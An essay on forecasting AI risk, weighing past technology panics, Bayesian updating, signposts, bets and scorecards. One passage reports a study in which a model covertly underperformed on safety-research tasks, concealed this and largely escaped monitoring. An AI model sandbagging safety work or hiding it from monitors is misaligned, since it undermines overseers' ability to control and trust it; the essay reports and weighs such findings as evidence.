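Some people make a similar argument against everyone who warns about AI. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. The journalist Kevin Roose, who moderated the discussion, added that people were discounting the warnings because new AI systems kept coming out without the world ending.

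Past fears of technology are a poor match for fears of AI. Victorian doctors worried that rail travel caused madness, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents, but neither group expected humanity to die out. A few people did think that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly told them it was safe, whereas many leading AI researchers share the fear of AI.

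People also cite the Y2K bug, a date fault that programmers feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. A warning that people act on can look false afterwards, so anyone whose prediction fails can excuse it by saying the warning prevented the harm. This can be tested in the Y2K case, because if preparation prevented the trouble, organisations that did little to prepare should have had more of it than the rest.

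Roose's version needs examples of failed predictions, and people who defend the warnings have publicly asked for them and received few. Many of the examples offered were proposals to regulate AI above a certain size, but a person can support a safety rule because of a 2% risk without predicting disaster. Another example was OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. The closest example to a false alarm came from a small protest group. Critics say it claimed that any model above a fairly low size threatened sudden extinction, then removed the claim from its website.

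How much a year without catastrophe should count against a forecast depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% a year gave five quiet years a 90% chance, so those years are almost no evidence against that view. At 10% a year, a quiet decade had only a 35% chance, so it should cut the odds on that view, relative to one that expected no catastrophe, to about a third of what they were. Forecasters who refuse to give dates or numbers, as Yudkowsky has often done with dates, can't be tested this way, so they get no credit for quiet years. Around the time of Roose's remark, one defender of the warnings did set a deadline, writing that if no AI capable of overpowering humanity exists within ten years, it will be fair to say that the safety movement cried wolf.

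### Warning signs that can now be checked

Fast progress in AI's abilities is the clearest sign so far. It should change estimates of when powerful AI will come, but both groups in the 2023 study had treated most measures of ability as weak evidence about catastrophe. A sceptic who now says that an Olympiad gold medal doesn't show AI will kill anyone is therefore not making an excuse after the event. Even so, expectations of harm have been rising along with expectations of progress. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) raised its forecasts of AI's impact over nine months. In the same institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so the superforecasters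 can consistently believe this and still give extinction a very low probability.

The crux about METR is still open. The sceptics had said that a finding of dangerous abilities would raise their estimates of the risk, and the worried group had said that years without one would reassure them. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of that July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review is reassuring about the models of 2026 but is little evidence about later ones, so it should lower the worried group's estimates only slightly.

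*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, comes closest to what worried researchers had long predicted, that an AI would quietly undermine the work meant to control it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks described as improving AI's abilities. Its responses didn't mention that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap.

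In 2023, the worried group's most important questions were about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, so the result is the kind of evidence they said would matter. The sceptics had named lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power, and the result involved neither. But they had also said that real demonstrations of dangers predicted in theory would shift their views, so they should give it some weight.

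The result has a milder reading. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought the model should arguably have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. A model that resists dubious work isn't necessarily seeking power. But the gap grew during training, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

If such a finding is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, a worried forecaster at 20% should move to 33% and a sceptic at 0.12% to 0.24%. Both have doubled their odds, but the gap between them has widened from 20 percentage points to 33. Raising the sceptic to 20% would take a likelihood ratio of about 208, or eight independent findings of this strength. This helps explain why the 2023 study found no near-term question that would close much of the gap. A worried forecaster who had thought the finding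 almost certain in both worlds should move much less.

### A low bar for attention

The philosopher Huw Price thinks AI risk deserves serious study even if the sceptics' numbers are nearly right. He has also defended cold fusion researchers, and he connects the two subjects. In 2012 he was planning a Cambridge research centre on existential risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that he told Rees some of the centre's subjects seemed "a bit flakey", and Rees answered that this was why the project was important.

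In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares this to other decisions where one mistake is worse than the other. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home one who is would be much worse, while courts require strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside. He accuses *Nature* of ignoring this in a 2023 editorial that dismissed talk of AI extinction as "fearmongering" and questioned the motives of the scientists involved.

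Price argues that ridicule does the most harm by driving away the people who could check a claim. In what he calls a reputation trap, scientists who study a disreputable subject risk their own standing, so few do, and the lack of respectable work then seems to confirm that the subject is worthless. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that other researchers had considered cold fusion "a career ender". AI researchers who worry about extinction were in a similar position in 2012, but much less so by 2023, when Price could name leading scientists among them.

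One objection is that the rule protects bad claims as well as good ones, because anyone can lower the bar for a theory by describing a bigger disaster or a bigger prize. A $100 million research programme that could avert a $100 trillion loss pays for itself if the danger has a one-in-a-million chance of being real. Inventors of free-energy machines could make the same calculation. Price saw this problem, and wondered in 2015 whether science could avoid reputation traps without "opening the floodgates".

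The rule needs two limits. First, a claim is worth studying only if the study could change someone's mind, so if supporters explain away every result, the claim deserves no research money, however high the stakes. Second, failed tests have to make the claim less probable. If supporters can discount each failure with an excuse, such as a finicky recipe, the claim stays probable enough for them to keep asking for money almost indefinitely. Cold fusion has had decades of failed tests.

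It takes less evidence to justify investigating a claim than to justify a drastic precaution. Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, like looking into cold fusion, takes relatively little money and time. Halting AI development would also delay medicines and other benefits, so it needs a stronger case.

Price's record shows how easily someone can go from thinking a claim deserves investigation to believing it. He proposed that a 5% chance was enough to make cold fusion worth investigating, which is reasonable. But he had also bet several critics that, within three years, Andrea Rossi or a Californian company, Brillouin Energy, would produce evidence making it more likely than not that their device worked. In March 2019 he still thought it much more likely than not that Brillouin's did. Three physicists judged the bets that year and decided against him on both, though they were more open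 to the idea that the field deserved attention. He later put the probability of claims by Clean Planet, the Japanese boiler developer, at 80% or more, and asked readers to judge them from a progress chart on its website. The company expected to start selling boilers in 2023 but did not.

Some of the critics who bet against Price belonged to Silicon Valley's rationalist community, which has done much to spread concern about AI risk. Price offered to introduce them to cold fusion researchers nearby, but they showed no interest. They could fairly say that people had already been checking cold fusion for 30 years, and that extinction is worse than missing a new energy source. But they can still be criticized for declining to look into an unlikely-sounding claim when their community asks outsiders to take one seriously.

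*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expresses this distinction mathematically. If one face of a six-sided die certainly has a star and three others might, the belief that a star will come up, based only on what is known, is 1/6. The plausibility, which also counts the faces that might have a star, is 4/6. Plausibility is a reasonable guide to what to investigate, but it can't justify a confident forecast because it is highest where people know least.

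The worried and the sceptical can therefore agree that AI risk deserves attention while disagreeing about how large it is. Many sceptics in the 2023 study thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and the sceptics' median forecast of 0.12% is 12,000 times the limit that Price took from aviation.

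## Which lessons carry over to AI forecasting

Cold fusion, Theranos, the EmDrive and LK-99 are good evidence of how people react to bad news, but not of how often enthusiasts turn out to be right, because the four cases were chosen for having failed. Choosing only successes, such as the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, would suggest that enthusiasts are always right.

### Technologies that experts wrongly dismissed

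Eliezer Yudkowsky used examples from that opposite list in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord used much the same ones in *The Precipice*. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". By Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

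A critic who shared most of their conclusions examined these examples and found each less clear than it looked. Wright made his remark in private, and the only source for it is his own recollection in 1908. Szilard may not have had his idea the day after Rutherford's dismissal, and the timing was no coincidence, because the dismissal had provoked him. Rutherford may also have been playing down a possibility that he thought dangerous. Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, so he may have been well calibrated. Ord had acknowledged several of these points in his footnotes.

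The critic's stronger objection was that someone searching for experts' blunders would probably find four good ones whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time. Finding them is therefore almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong.

Defenders of the examples had decent replies. One said that Fermi's exact number matters less than that a leading physicist, three years ahead, lacked the information he needed to see a chain reaction coming. Another suggested counting surprises within a fixed list of technologies. If there have been about 100 very important technologies, and two of them surprised almost everyone, then the chance that the next one will do the same is at least 2%, regardless of how anyone found the two examples. The second argument is better, but a 2% chance is a reason to prepare for a surprise without expecting one.

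A fair test would use a list of technologies drawn up before the outcomes were known. Forecasting tournaments come closest, because the organisers write the questions in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated green hydrogen, so its results don't justify general enthusiasm or general doubt about new technologies.

### How AI differs from the failed technologies

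The most obvious difference between AI and the technologies that failed is that AI works. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Unlike cold fusion, it has customers who can tell within a day whether it is useless to them.

Most disputes about AI are about how capable it will become and when, and a failed prediction about either seldom refutes a view outright. The Dresden test left the EmDrive's supporters with almost no case, whereas a slow year for AI only pushes forecasts later. AI forecasters should therefore expect to make many modest revisions, like the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, and should seldom need to abandon a view overnight. The excuse that only the timing was off will also be true for them more often than it was for Shawyer,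 so it will be harder to tell when it is false.

Much of the evidence about AI is public because anyone can test a released model, but the evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development is mostly held by companies with a financial stake in the answer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's team, compares estimates that differ widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, their average estimate was a fourfold speedup. Kokotajlo settled on twofold. He thought the employees probably overestimated, but argued that a constant bias would not affect the trend in their answers.

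Outsiders know even less about the largest training runs. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had trained anything substantially bigger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but it was extremely uncertain. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt thinks Anthropic may never release some of the evidence needed to settle its early-2027 forecast. This secrecy partly resembles that of Theranos, although outsiders can test the AI companies' products.

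### Naming signposts in advance

Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. She picks a signpost, such as an AI passing a particular test by the end of next year, and gives it a 70% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The signpost's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 45%. Her confidence in fast progress should rise to 0.35 / 0.45, or about 78%, if the AI passes the test in time, and fall to 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%, if it doesn't.

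| Outcome | Probability | Confidence in fast progress afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The signpost occurs | 45% | 78% |
| It does not occur | 55% | 27% |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 50% |

A forecaster's current confidence should equal the average of the confidence she expects to have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose she says that a pass would raise her confidence in fast progress to 78%, and that a failure would also raise it, to 60%, because it would suggest that companies were hiding their best models. The weighted average of those two numbers is 68%, so she should already be at 68%, and a failure should lower her confidence to 60%. If she insists that neither outcome could lower her confidence, then neither can raise it. She must think a pass is equally likely under fast and slow progress, so the result is not evidence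 for either.

The AI Futures team sometimes reasons this way. In its April 2026 update, the team treats the fact that some AI company researchers still expect automation soon as mild evidence that it will come early, because if nobody at the companies expected it by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The form of the argument is right, but the evidence should get little weight, as the team says, because a few researchers at any AI company would probably be optimistic even if progress were about to slow.

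A member of the AI Futures Project also told a reader how a year of results would affect the team's certainty. If automation still looked as close as before, or closer, the team would probably be slightly more confident of its dates. If it looked further away, the team might be less confident, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. On average, uncertainty should shrink. The answer is consistent and better than most forecasters manage, but it includes no numbers.

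A good signpost also needs a reasonable chance of going either way. The one in the example moves the forecaster by 25 percentage points on average. An event with a 2% chance under fast progress and a 0.1% chance under slow progress would raise her probability of fast progress to 95% if it happened. But it almost certainly won't, so the average move is only about one point.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure built on this idea to look for good signposts of AI risk. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates of that chance. For comparison, they also rated the AI questions that had attracted the most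 forecasters on two public platforms. The table gives some of the highest-scoring questions from each source. The scores show how informative each question was, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Question | Source | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people in one country out of their assets, elections or free movement by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
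| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| An effort to align very advanced AI succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in a long-running bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That is a large gain from a deliberate search, but the evidence is thin because it comes from eight people making quick guesses about tiny probabilities. The best signposts are also disasters, so they would arrive late. The scores also depend on how far people say they will change their forecasts. When events went against them, Tetlock's hedgehogs changed theirs only 19% as much as they had said they should, and nobody will know whether these raters do better until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

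The work took 17 months, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview next time. It takes less work to ask people what they would conclude from results that don't exist yet. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how AI would affect research and society given various hypothetical findings.

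Yudkowsky tried an even simpler test. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%. Yudkowsky thought the silence was more revealing than the answers, since someone who can tell what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to tell what will be impossible in two. That is fair, although people who know a field well may also dislike being put on the spot.

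In the same essay he describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. He argues that evidence of approaching AI will always be open to dispute, and that no alarm will make it socially safe to react. A signpost that both sides have agreed on could partly serve as that alarm because everyone would have said beforehand what it meant, though it might be weaker evidence than the smoke.

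Kokotajlo's team came close to this when it listed what it would watch in 2026 and gave figures from its scenario. By the end of the year, AI should be making AI software research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company should have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. But the AI Futures Project gave two figures for the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Its 2025 model implied about three working weeks at the scenario's pace, and its newer model implied about a year. A result of three months would be well ahead of the first figure and well behind the second, so the team would have to say which one it will use before the result comes in.

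### Writing resolution criteria

Polymarket and Metaculus gave very different probabilities for LK-99 partly because they had written different rules. Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict how a group would later judge AI's progress. Someone who is sure that 30 of 100 judges will call progress rapid would answer 30%, while thinking there is no chance that most of them will, so it is a mistake to treat that answer as a 30% chance of rapid progress. The error could be found because the question's wording had been published. The institute revised its report, and the blogger titotal published an explanation of what had gone wrong.

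Precise rules can also leave out what people care about. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a critic asked what it would mean for half of all people to be "permanently unemployable" and not just unemployed, and predicted that such milestones would become less useful as they got closer. The person who replied agreed that the milestones were vague but knew of no precise alternative for estimating how long people have left to influence AI. Several narrow questions are probably better than one vague one, but forecasters then have to argue about how the narrow questions bear on the broad one, with no resolution criteria to settle the disagreement.

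### Publishing scorecards

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Readers can't interpret this 48% success rate without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time. Adding a probability to each one would take almost no effort and would let readers check the writers' calibration.

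Forecasters who grade themselves also decide what counts as a hit. The AI Futures Project judged that most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 were on pace, but acknowledged that some were already true when it published them. One reader would have given a lower grade, and complained that the scenario predicted models would be "frequently" updated without specifying how often.

Outside graders don't have that conflict, but they make their own mistakes. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". It lists in advance the conditions that would change a grade, which few graders do. But its table gives 2040 as the median date in the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose headline figure was 2047. It also reports that expert medians have moved to about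 2033, but in the table that date comes from Metaculus, where anyone can forecast.

Nobody in these examples has shown that publishing a scorecard improves later forecasts. The case for publishing one rests on the tournaments, where forecasters who could see their scores throughout the season revised their forecasts by nearly the right amount.

### Keeping a log of reasons

A written log is more reliable than memory. Many of Tetlock's experts misremembered their own forecasts, and even careful AI forecasters forget why they changed theirs. Eli Lifland's median date for AI at the level of top experts moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 in mid-2024. When he later reconstructed the record for the AI Futures Project, he wrote of the first change, "I forget exactly why I updated", and guessed that it was because of GPT-4 and other fast progress. He had also forgotten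 the reason for the second change, but thought it was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AI sooner.

Those two changes took 15 years off his forecast, more than all his later revisions combined. From December 2024 onwards he could name the evidence for each revision, so outsiders can check whether he counted the same evidence twice. They can't do that for a change whose cause he has forgotten. People rarely write down their friends' influence at the time, and his candour about it is the most useful part of the log.

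Publishing a revised forecast can bring unwelcome press coverage. In January 2026 *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several outlets also reported the default date on the team's website as Kokotajlo's opinion, although it came from Lifland's settings. Forecasters who expect such coverage may prefer to revise quietly or not at all.

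### Betting

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against AI 2027 and had confirmed two bets within weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Lifland, a member of the team, had a median forecast of 2030 for that milestone, so by his estimate the team was more likely to lose the bet than win it.

In the other bet, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pays $800 if AI 2027 proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, and receives $100 if it doesn't. The AI 2027 team profits on average if the scenario has more than an 11% chance of matching the essay. The team member who announced the bet complained that it was "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, and with the stakes as published, this means he put the chance below 11%. He was probably half joking, but the bet still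 led him to reveal more about his confidence in the scenario than most interviews would.

The team found that most of the bets people offered depended on whether there would be an explosion of AI progress in 2027 or 2028. Ten such bets would all test the same belief, so the team asked for conditional bets on what would happen if the explosion came.

Refusing to bet on a forecast is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe it. One sceptic put the chance of human-level AI within a decade far below 0.05% but still declined to bet, because he doubted that such bets were legal or enforceable and didn't want to risk money on a stunt. Even at odds of 0.05%, he would have had to tie up about $2,000 for ten years to win a dollar. People who expect AI to upend the economy or kill everyone may decline because they doubt that their winnings would be worth anything.

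Public markets work best where specialists already publish good forecasts. According to Scientific American, Polymarket gave a 34% chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record and Kalshi gave 32%, close to the 28% that a climate scientist calculated from satellite-era data. There is no equally trusted calculation for AI. AI markets could also attract insiders. Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets placed on María Corina Machado hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, and employees of AI companies could similarly bet using what they know about unreleased models. Their trades might make the price more accurate, but outsiders who expect to lose to them have good reason to stay away.

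### Paying for criticism

Cold fusion researchers stopped criticising each other because they felt besieged, and outsiders no longer bothered to criticise them. Kokotajlo's team instead offered bounties for errors. In 2025 it awarded $500 to a critic who had examined its timelines model in detail and shown, among other things, that a graph the team had publicised did not represent the model's typical results. Lifland first replied that the criticisms were not strong enough to change his overall median forecast much, then added that they might be. That July he changed his median to a date two years later, partly because of corrections to the model.

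Paying $500 for a criticism that moves a forecast by even one year is cheap, though the critic's time was worth far more than the prize. A bounty's weakness is that the people being criticized decide what earns it. The team paid for specific mistakes, but another reader made the broader complaint that it had chosen values for uncertain inputs to match what it already believed. Lifland answered that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done so to some extent, and agreed that the many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust the forecasts.

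That complaint still applies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods of forecasting when coding will be automated had "independently" given nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The team concedes that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. It would be a better test if different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's results.

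Some critics don't object because they expect it to have no effect. A well-known opponent of publishing dates, whom the team had interviewed while planning the scenario, later said this was why he hadn't pushed back. A team member replied that an objection before the launch would probably have changed the title. Paying someone to object might have prevented this misunderstanding.

### Following people who leave

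Every community in these cases lost members whose later opinions nobody recorded, so the evidence has survivorship bias. LEAP, the three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, is a first step toward fixing this in AI forecasting. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact on society, and the panel's forecasts rose. The rise shows that people changed their minds only if the comparison is limited to those who answered both times.

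Dropouts are a serious risk, since about half of the experts left the 2022 tournament before the end. Organisers could agree with each panellist at the start to pay for one last forecast and a reason for leaving if they drop out. That still wouldn't reach people who drift away from AI safety groups, forums or companies without ever joining a panel. Following them would mean listing members of a community now and writing to them every year, including those who have lost interest.

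### Keeping jobs and status separate from the forecast

Scaramuzzi's promotion made cold fusion harder to give up, while Kokotajlo's job delayed a forecast. His 2021 essay promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him the next year and limited what he could say in public, and the sequel appeared only after he left in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten. A count of public forecasts from those years would have missed one of the best informed. His team also has a stake in how AI develops. Another member's investment firm had put money into Anthropic early on, and an organisation set up to forecast dramatic AI progress would have less to do if progress were undramatic. The team has nevertheless published later dates as well as earlier ones.

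Relying only on independent forecasters would exclude the people who know most. Yudkowsky argues that the best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough comes, and that everyone else will feel it is decades away until it happens. Fermi stopped doubting the chain reaction once he was close enough to the work to see how to build the reactor. If something similar is true of AI, the most valuable forecasts will come from employees who own shares in the companies they are describing. Forecasters can't remove this conflict of interest, but they can ask insiders for measurements and dated predictions, which outsiders can check, and give much less weight to insiders' general confidence.
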